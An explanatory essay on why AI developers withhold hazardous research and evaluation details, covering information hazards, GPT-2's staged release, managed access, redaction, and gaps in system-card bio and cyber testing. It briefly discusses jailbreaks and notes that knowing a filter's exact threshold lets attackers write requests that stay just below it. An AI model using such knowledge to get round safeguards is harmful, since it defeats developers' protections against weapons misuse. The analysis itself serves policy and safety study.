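# Withholding AI research and evaluation details because they are hazardous

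## What is hazard-based withholding, and how does it differ from other secrecy?

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

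Hazard-based withholding is when a developer keeps information back because publishing it could help someone cause harm. The information may be a model, a training method, a test result or a way of attacking a system. Withholding it conflicts with the field's habit of sharing much of its work freely. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) found this conflict within the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of the declaration's principles is to restrict public access when misuse is likely and would endanger health or safety, and another is to keep AI research open to everyone.

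### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true "information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The word "true" excludes lies and mistakes. A false report that a drug is safe can kill people, but the remedy is correction rather than secrecy.

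Showing that a finding is hazardous under this definition also does not show that anyone should hide it. Bostrom did not weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits, and he thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. Where a response is necessary, suppression is only one option. People can choose not to seek certain knowledge, as a film-goer skips reviews to avoid spoilers, and if information is dangerous because it is incomplete, they can publish the rest.

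Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the way information travels. Four of his categories matter for AI research, and a family hiding birthday presents from its children can illustrate them all:

- **Data hazard:** the danger lies in specifics. A note on the fridge gives the exact shelf where the presents are.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, without details. A child hears that a cousin found her presents a week early, and starts searching.
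- **Attention hazard:** someone points to a thing that anybody could have noticed. The children walk past the hall cupboard every day until a parent forbids them to open it.
- **Template hazard:** an example invites copying. A girl watches her brother peel back the tape on a parcel and close it again, and needs no explanation.

A developer can block one of these channels and leave another open. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the data, in this case the methods, but published the idea. Cryptographers can learn from the statement that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that they do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer family of cryptographic methods that the US standards agency NIST has approved. Attackers can use this information to narrow their search, but everyone else can use it to decide which systems to replace and with what. The companies presumably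 judged that the benefit of the warning outweighed the risk of helping attackers.

Attention hazards cause more disagreement. Bostrom held that drawing attention to public information can do further harm, because an attacker faces a huge number of possible methods and anyone who singles out the best ones shortens the search. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on safety disclosures by AI developers, is narrower. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model produces if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than such a model. California's rule is easier to apply, but Bostrom's account seems closer to how an attacker works, particularly when a model can gather scattered facts and rank them.

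Secrecy can attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom thought the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### What a developer can keep back

The most consequential item is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards or cut off a user.

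Developers can also withhold the training methods and data that someone could use to build a similar model, the questions they use to test for dangerous abilities, and the results of those tests. Many of the published results appear in a system card, a document that the developer releases with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. Attack techniques are another category of information that can be withheld. The best known is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

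Concern about several of these items is not new. In 2023, when outside testers had only recently begun checking models such as GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up a list of ways in which such testing could itself do damage. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They named four kinds of hazardous information:

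- **Results**, which could encourage governments or others to invest in new weapons. The group recalled a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.
- **Test datasets**, on which someone could train a model to be better at the dangerous task.
- **Elicitation techniques**, meaning the prompts and extra training that bring out abilities a model does not show by default.
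- **Trained models** that researchers make dangerous on purpose in order to study them. The group compared the most ambitious work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research in virology.

Most of this was a warning about future systems, but by September 2026 at least one developer was describing a system it already had. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Researchers call such help "uplift" and measure it against what the person could do without the model.

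Descriptions of safeguards raise a similar problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats them as sensitive, though *Model evaluation for extreme risks* did not include them in its list. Knowing the exact threshold at which a filter blocks a request lets an outside evaluator test the filter properly, but it also lets an attacker write requests that stay just below it.

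### Between full publication and silence

Whittlestone and Ovadya divided the choice into what to release, when, and to whom. They also pointed out that ordinary AI research is rarely open in all three respects. Few laboratories publish a system that others can simply run, and many leave out the models, data or code needed to replicate the work easily. Their reasons are often practical or commercial. It is therefore fairer to compare hazard-based withholding with what a developer would normally have published than with full disclosure.

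**Delay** postpones publication. In coordinated disclosure, computer security researchers tell those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public, usually with a deadline for going public. In staged release, a developer similarly publishes a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, and watches for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

A **summary** leaves out some of the content. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and allows them to do so in a system card. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar approach for risk models, which are structured estimates of how an AI system might lead to harm. They would share the general insights widely and reserve detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted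 technical bodies. Some thought that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and carry over less well to new settings. If they are right, a good summary can omit the numbers and still keep much of what is useful to readers.

**Redaction** removes particular passages and leaves the rest. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that reason step by step, cuts procedural details, materials, bypass steps and evasion strategies from the dangerous outputs it prints. It keeps the name of the model, the type of failure and enough context to show what went wrong. A cruder redaction can remove that information too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report from which Anthropic removed an entire incident. Anthropic also published a review of the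 report in which one of its own Claude models objected that the company could have included a more abstract account of the incident.

**Managed access** gives sensitive material only to people who have passed a check of their identity and purpose. The policy for *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous biomedical requests, keeps the unredacted high-risk prompts and the most severe responses out of public repositories. Applicants should state their purpose, institution and plan for handling the data, and agree not to pass the material on or use it to make a model more capable. They may receive only the part they need for their research. For outside evaluators, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests a controlled environment where they can examine filters and thresholds for a limited time while the company logs what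 they do.

Developers manage access to models in the same way. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in those fields. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

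### Four reasons for secrecy

Hazard is only one reason a developer might withhold something. Secrecy for other reasons has different targets and should end at different times.

| Reason | Whom the secrecy should exclude | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Anyone who might use the information to cause harm, at home or abroad | Defenders have fixed the flaw or built protection, or the information has spread so far that secrecy no longer helps |
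| Competition | Rival developers | Rivals have caught up, or the information has lost its commercial value |
| Protection from foreign states | Hostile governments, their armed forces and their spies | Those governments have the same capability, or officials decide that secrecy has stopped paying |
| Valid tests | Models in training, and developers tempted to train for the test | Nobody relies on the test any longer |

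Bostrom's categories make similar distinctions. He distinguished an "enemy hazard", where information strengthens someone who threatens us, from a "competitiveness hazard", where it merely strengthens a rival. For example, a job applicant may lose out to a rival who knows more but means no harm to anyone. With a "development hazard", the technology itself is prone to accidents or to abuse by many kinds of people, whether or not a contest already exists. Bostrom acknowledged that the borders are vague and that one technology can pose several of these hazards at once.

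Secrecy to protect against foreign states has the longest legal history of the four. In the United States it includes the "born secret" doctrine, under which nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists. This kind of secrecy is also hard to sustain. Bostrom suggested that a leading country may be unable to keep its weapons technology secret once it is more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. In that case, faster discovery would advance both sides without widening the gap.

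Keeping test questions secret so that a test stays valid has nothing to do with danger. If the questions appear online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Shevlane and colleagues recommended private, "held-out" tests for this reason. They also worried about deliberate cheating, which they compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model has to estimate how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. Once the academics publish their results, the questions lose most of their value for testing later models, so this reason for secrecy no longer applies. Tests also leak by accident, and the Claude review that The Next Web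 describes noted that some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into training data.

A single report can be redacted for both hazard and commercial reasons. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the full text of Anthropic's report before redaction. Anthropic had attributed four of its five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found these labels broadly fair, but judged that one of the four "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive without containing intellectual property, and would have labelled the public safety passage "public safety and operational security". Commercial reasons therefore outnumbered hazard four to one, though five passages from one company cannot show how common that ratio is. Because reasons can differ within one report, and a developer could cite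 a hazard as cover for a commercial interest, readers should ask for the reason behind each redaction separately.

A developer may withhold a set of test questions about dangerous pathogens both because models could memorise the answers and because someone could train a model on the questions to gain the dangerous skill. Once the developer stops using the test, only the second reason still applies. A developer who treats the two reasons as one might then publish the questions as a courtesy to other researchers, which would be a mistake.

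Developers can also withhold information from competitors, as they would a trade secret, but do so to protect the public. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a developer who saw a rival's strong results before release might rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. They suggested that developers tell each other promptly about unexpected alignment problems, in which a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend, but report dangerous abilities only when a model passes a high threshold.

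Rules on withholding focus more on the reason than on the end date. Under California's SB 53, developers may redact the documents the law requires to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, but they need not say when they will restore the missing passage. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes stricter requirements for researchers, who would have to explain who could misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, check whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, state the chosen level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Omitting any of these would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

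The December statement would not meet that standard. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but they set no date or condition for publishing their methods. Completing that move would not remove the hazard, because the methods stay dangerous as long as other people's systems depend on the weaker cryptography.

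## What did the staged release of GPT-2 do, and what followed from it?

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues a user's text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was releasing only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

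Like the December 2026 statement on cryptography, the announcement gave no date for publishing the rest, but OpenAI promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It released the full model in November 2019. OpenAI had acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, while the field discussed what such models might do.

### Four releases in nine months

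| Date in 2019 | Largest public model | Released with it | Larger models still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text | Three |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector | Two |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template for sharing agreements | One |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector | None |

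GPT-2 models with more parameters, or weights, generally wrote more coherent text. In February, OpenAI also withheld the training code and training data. It later published only part of the data.

OpenAI first described a "staged release" in May, after its original announcement. It judged that the 355 million parameter model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and that many groups could already train something similar. At the same time, it began sharing the two largest models privately with researchers. By August it had four partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute.

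This was an early form of managed access. Partners could use the model only for approved research. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and share any paper with it 30 days before submitting to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's main report on the release, found that these agreements were slow to negotiate. It suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, an approach some genetics databases use.

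### What OpenAI looked for between releases

OpenAI monitored public forums for plans to misuse the model. It found discussions of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no evidence that anyone had carried one out. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussions, which would make the announcement an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. By November, OpenAI had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions.

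Forums are a poor place to look for the most capable attackers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals were harder to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also could not show whether withholding the model had worked, because the forums would have looked much the same whether withholding had prevented misuse or hardly anyone had wanted to misuse GPT-2.

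**Credibility.** Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their early work, they had the model continue the opening of a New York Times article. They generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions and used only the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355 million parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two largest models scored about 75%, statistically similar to the Times. When OpenAI released the 774 million parameter model in August, it cited a slightly wider gap from one group of readers in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% for GPT-2 against 83% for the Times, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing models.

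Choosing the best stories by hand makes a model's output look better than it usually is, so Kreps and McCain then removed that step. OpenAI used each model to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a script deleted adverts and other stray text. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355 million parameter model, 6.72 for the 774 million parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant.

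Readers often noticed errors and explained them away, though one complained that a story by the 355-million-parameter model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

In its November post *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI gave the small difference between its two largest models as a reason to release the largest. This argument is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had itself released the smaller of the two three months earlier, and a developer who releases models in small enough steps can make every step look harmless. To judge the whole release, the developer would also have to consider what people could do before the first step.

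If websites could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, releasing the model would be less hazardous. OpenAI's simple detector, published in May, relied on how often words and pairs of words appear. When the model chose its words without restriction, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. By November OpenAI had a detector based on a different language model, RoBERTa, and this detector was right about 95% of the time for the largest version.

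In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use. Suppose that a website receives a million posts, of which a model wrote 10,000, and that its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. The detector catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by people, so people wrote about five in six of the posts it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 by people.

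An attacker can make detection harder by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its simple detector fell to 76%. Publishing a detector also carries a risk, since attackers can use it to check whether their text will evade detection. OpenAI recognised this risk but published the RoBERTa detector to help other researchers.

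**Extremist propaganda.** Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute collected white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. They then compared the vocabulary and topics of the output with the source material. Each copy quickly picked up the right vocabulary and mostly kept to its ideology, with some lapses. For example, the white supremacist copy produced a few lines saying that the left must destroy Christianity, and then went back to attacks on Islam.

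The Middlebury researchers also ran the output through Grover, a fake-news detector from the University of Washington. In a small sample, Grover missed most of the fine-tuned text. But it rarely labeled human writing as machine-generated, so the researchers argued that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

This study came closest to the harms OpenAI feared. It showed that someone with a collection of extremist texts could make GPT-2 produce similar texts. It did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, or whether extremist groups were short of propaganda. OpenAI still released the full model in November, and reported the result at the same time.

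### Copies of GPT-2

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them did not publish their models. The two best-known copies came from students, who made opposite decisions about publishing.

Connor Leahy announced in June that he had trained his own 1.5 billion parameter version and would release it on July 1. Google had lent him the computing power for free through a research programme, and he spent another €600 to €800 of his own. Leahy thought OpenAI was wrong and published a long defence of his plan, but he also asked people to change his mind. *The hacker learns to trust*, a discussion post that collects extracts from his essays, recounts that an hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers did not persuade him to withhold the model, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety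 nonprofit, did. Leahy still stood by most of his case for releasing GPT-2, but he had come to expect that someone would build a truly dangerous model one day, and he thought researchers should by then be used to respecting each other's safety concerns.

Leahy gave up less by withholding his model than it first appeared. In a short *Addendum*, he admitted that it was much weaker than OpenAI's. On WikiText-2, a test of how well a model predicts text where lower scores are better, it scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He withheld it partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message.

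Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy in August. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes how they rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and trained the model on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, also provided by Google. Its scores were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Anyone could therefore download a model of that size at least two months before OpenAI released its own.

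Withholding GPT-2 made it harder to copy, but not for long. Leahy had to guess at details that OpenAI had left out, and his mistakes left his model far behind OpenAI's. The Brown students avoided some of this guesswork because another laboratory had published the code for its model, Grover, and that code needed only modest changes.

Better communication might have helped. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they could learn little about other groups' progress. Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success.

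### The case for releasing Grover

Grover could write fake news as well as detect it. Its developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking each application. *Why We Released Grover* (2019), led by Rowan Zellers, explained this policy and argued that the immediate danger was small. Useful propaganda has to stay on message, and keeping Grover on message would still take a lot of human labour. A serious attacker would not need Grover, because the largest version cost only $35,000 to train and such an attacker could afford to train a bigger model.

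Zellers also argued that defenders need strong generators to study. Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on what the attacker did. It also recognised GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without any training on them.

The Middlebury study counts against part of this argument. Fine-tuning kept GPT-2 largely on message without a person directing each article, and Grover failed to recognise most of the fine-tuned model's text. Defenders also do not always need the model itself, since researchers could train detectors on the samples OpenAI had published, about 250,000 for each model and setting. They would still need the weights to find out what a fine-tuned model can do, so Zellers's argument is stronger for studying attacks than for building detectors.

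Zellers was dissatisfied with the arrangement because checking applicants took time and the team had made up the rules by itself. He suggested that the reviewers of a scientific paper might vote on whether to release its model. The team published the largest version too, several months later, according to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

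Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision from the first day. Jeremy Howard, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), described the academic reaction as largely negative, with academics saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. Whittlestone and Ovadya recorded that Zachary Lipton thought the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

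OpenAI's conduct had made this suspicion more plausible. In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement but had given academics no access. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. OpenAI had published a list of possible harms but no proper risk assessment, so other researchers could not judge whether its fears were reasonable.

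The samples did not settle how dangerous GPT-2 was. OpenAI's best-known example was a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang noted that the unicorns had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang saw nothing in the samples that a malicious person could use directly, and compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which does limited damage because everybody knows that photographs can be faked. Such awareness may limit the harm from a single fake article, but it is less reassuring about spam, which does harm partly through volume.

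A second complaint was that withholding the model hurt science. Few universities could afford to train such a model, so academics depended on laboratories that published theirs. In an interview reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, said that withholding had put academics "at a big disadvantage". EFF cited BERT, a language model that had already led to a great deal of new research less than six months after Google released it. EFF also worried that companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would follow OpenAI's example.

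EFF's best argument concerned the phrase "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure that OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. With GPT-2, there was no software maker to warn, OpenAI had set no deadline, and no patch could make the public immune to fake news. Gokaslan made a similar comparison in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, noting that security researchers often wait only about a month. The critics were right that OpenAI had not explained what should happen during the delay.

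OpenAI answered that it was testing a norm. It had called the decision an experiment from the beginning and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to practise before they arrived. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its stages to give others a complete example to learn from.

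This answer makes the decision difficult to fault. Misuse would have shown that OpenAI was right to be careful, and without misuse the staged release could still be defended as practice. A fairer test is whether other developers took the same approach, and to some extent they did. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs, an AI start-up, published only a version of its text generator similar in size to the public ones. Salesforce, however, published its full model at once. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that the danger made openness more important.

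People concerned with policy were more sympathetic than researchers. Their reactions were largely positive, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some engineers also saw value in the precedent. Chip Huyen of Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might give later projects another option.

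Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that released large language models and explained its reasons in *Why release a large language model*. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought that well-funded actors would get the technology whatever anyone else did. OpenAI had concluded that its staged release mainly affected people of low and middling ability. If both were right, the delay mainly affected people who would have done little harm.

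Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later*, a comment on an essay by Jack Clark, that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, later compared the release to a problem traders face when they are right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Developers still release models in stages, but the stages are now more often groups of users than model sizes. OpenAI released GPT-2 as a series of increasingly large models that anyone could download. In 2026, developers more often limit access to certain groups of users at each stage and keep the model on their own servers. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of making it generally available. OpenAI's September plan for Astra similarly reserved the strongest cybersecurity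 abilities for trusted testers.

EFF's objection has less force when a model is good at finding flaws in software, because someone can usually repair them. Limiting the model to trusted users for a few months can give the people who can repair the flaws a head start, if they are among those users and make the repairs. For GPT-2, the delay mostly gave researchers time to study the problem.

The evidence of danger has changed too. In 2019 OpenAI had a list of possible harms and some impressive samples. Later studies measured whether generated text was believable, detectable or ideologically consistent, and the worst plausible outcome was a lot of convincing spam and propaganda. By 2026 developers were testing models on specific dangerous tasks before release. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could offer uplift on chemical and biological weapons, and the cryptographic weaknesses were actual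 discoveries, which are stronger evidence than a forecast.

Outsiders are less able to check this evidence. GPT-2's critics could download the model after nine months and judge its dangers themselves. People who doubt the case for restricting a model in 2026 usually have to rely on what its developer publishes and on the few outside testers the developer has given access.

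## What do developers leave out of system cards about biological and cyber tests?

For most outsiders, a system card is the main evidence of how dangerous a model is. Cards include many scores but much less detail about the tests that produced them. Developers often have a good reason to withhold that detail, because a realistic test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain information that would help someone make one. But they also leave out details that would be useless to an attacker.

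### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. It starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, want to make and use a known weapon. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps them. In CB-2, a well-funded team wants to develop a new weapon but lacks one of the few specialists in the world who could show it how. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for that specialist.

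The testers then choose tasks that resemble the difficult parts of the project. For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long planning tasks in virology, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of whether it could get past the safety checks at companies that make DNA to order. Models often refuse such requests, which makes it hard to tell whether they can do the task, so Anthropic ran some of the tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

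Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0, meaning nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, meaning rare insights that few experts could provide. They gave each scenario a separate rating for feasibility. A program graded the DNA test, using five criteria for each of ten pathogens. Anthropic warned that this program may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards.

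Scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same task. Experts averaged 22.1% on the virology questions. For a CB-2 test in which the model designs RNA sequences, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics had already tested 57 people who work in machine learning and biology. The developer also sets a threshold, the score at which it starts to worry. Anthropic considers a score notable if it is above 0.80 on the planning tasks, or at or above the expert average on the virology questions.

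Some of these parts would help an attacker much more than others. Detailed grading criteria are probably among the most sensitive because they work as an answer key. For example, a question about why an experiment failed may teach the reader little, but its marking guide contains the fix. The tasks show which steps the testers think are hard, and a complete threat model describes an attack from beginning to end. The warnings by Shevlane and colleagues about test datasets and elicitation techniques apply here too.

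The human baseline and the threshold are much safer to publish. Knowing that experts scored 22.1%, for example, is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Companies have tried to agree on which test details to leave out. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which came out of discussions with experts, divides the details of biological tests into three groups.

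| Tier | Who should see it | What belongs in it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, the field of biology, the type of test, the participants' background, the models tested, harmless example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Outsiders need this to judge and compare tests, and it gives attackers little help |
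| 2 | Trusted researchers, government agencies, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and an outline of how testers improved the model's performance | Specialists can use it to improve their tests, but it could direct attackers to dangerous abilities |
| 3 | The developer, the evaluator and others who must act on it, including national security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test datasets | The risks outweigh the benefits even within a trusted network |

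Under this scheme, information should go to a wider group only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. For example, the Forum wants public reports on benchmarks to include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed.

Many items can change tier depending on the results. For example, naming a model does no harm if a study finds that it is no help to an attacker, but it shows attackers which model to use if the model gives dangerous answers and has weak safeguards. The Forum gives conflicting advice about public models with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. In one passage it recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. In another it advises against publishing which model has such a weakness.

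Some experts think developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, the details reveal little that is hazardous. Once a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This reduces the hazard, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. If one card has suddenly much less detail than the last, attackers might also infer that the newer model is worth their attention.

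The experts also disagreed about elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Many wanted developers to publish these methods, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. The Forum found no consensus and put an outline of the methods in Tier 2. It suggests developers could still tell the public how many hours they spent, or that they gave the model tools.

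The Forum keeps training data in Tier 3 partly because it could be misused and partly because it is proprietary. It also allows companies to keep detailed methods out of public reports for either reason. A reader therefore cannot tell from an item's tier why a company withheld it.

### Biology in recent system cards

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains much of what the Forum puts in Tier 1, including scores, thresholds, the model's weaknesses and short descriptions of the tests. It does not describe the attack scenarios the experts developed, and gives only a chart of their ratings and some general comments. Two chemists thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Without the scenarios, a reader cannot tell whether the third chemist chose a harder problem or marked more strictly.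 Anthropic gives no reason for the omission where it reports these results.

Anthropic describes a defensive exercise in much more detail. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Anthropic names the fungus and explains who was on the teams. Teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other teams.

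Anthropic released the next versions on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes another team exercise in its biology results. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. An attacker would gain almost nothing from the answer, so hazard is a poor reason for leaving it out.

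OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, Sol, describes a biological test whose details OpenAI withheld. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of Astra without the usual safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, to try to draw out sensitive, non-public information about existing and new biological threats. OpenAI held the exercise in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group.

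In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI explains that publishing specific findings could be dangerous "by drawing attention to harmful biological insights", which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. OpenAI did publish the experts' overall verdict that Astra struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats. A model can be bad at inventing threats in general and still produce one idea that is too dangerous to publish, so the secrecy is compatible with this verdict. But some of the Forum's experts want more detail when a developer reports that a model lacks an ability, as OpenAI did here. Readers have to rely on a short extract from an internal report.

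Developers can withhold less if they test harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company Sequitur Research built a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI can describe such a test openly. It is harder to publish what the result implies about weapons, and the Forum puts detailed interpretation of stand-in tests in Tier 2. OpenAI had little interpretation to withhold here, because it had not yet decided what score would be concerning.

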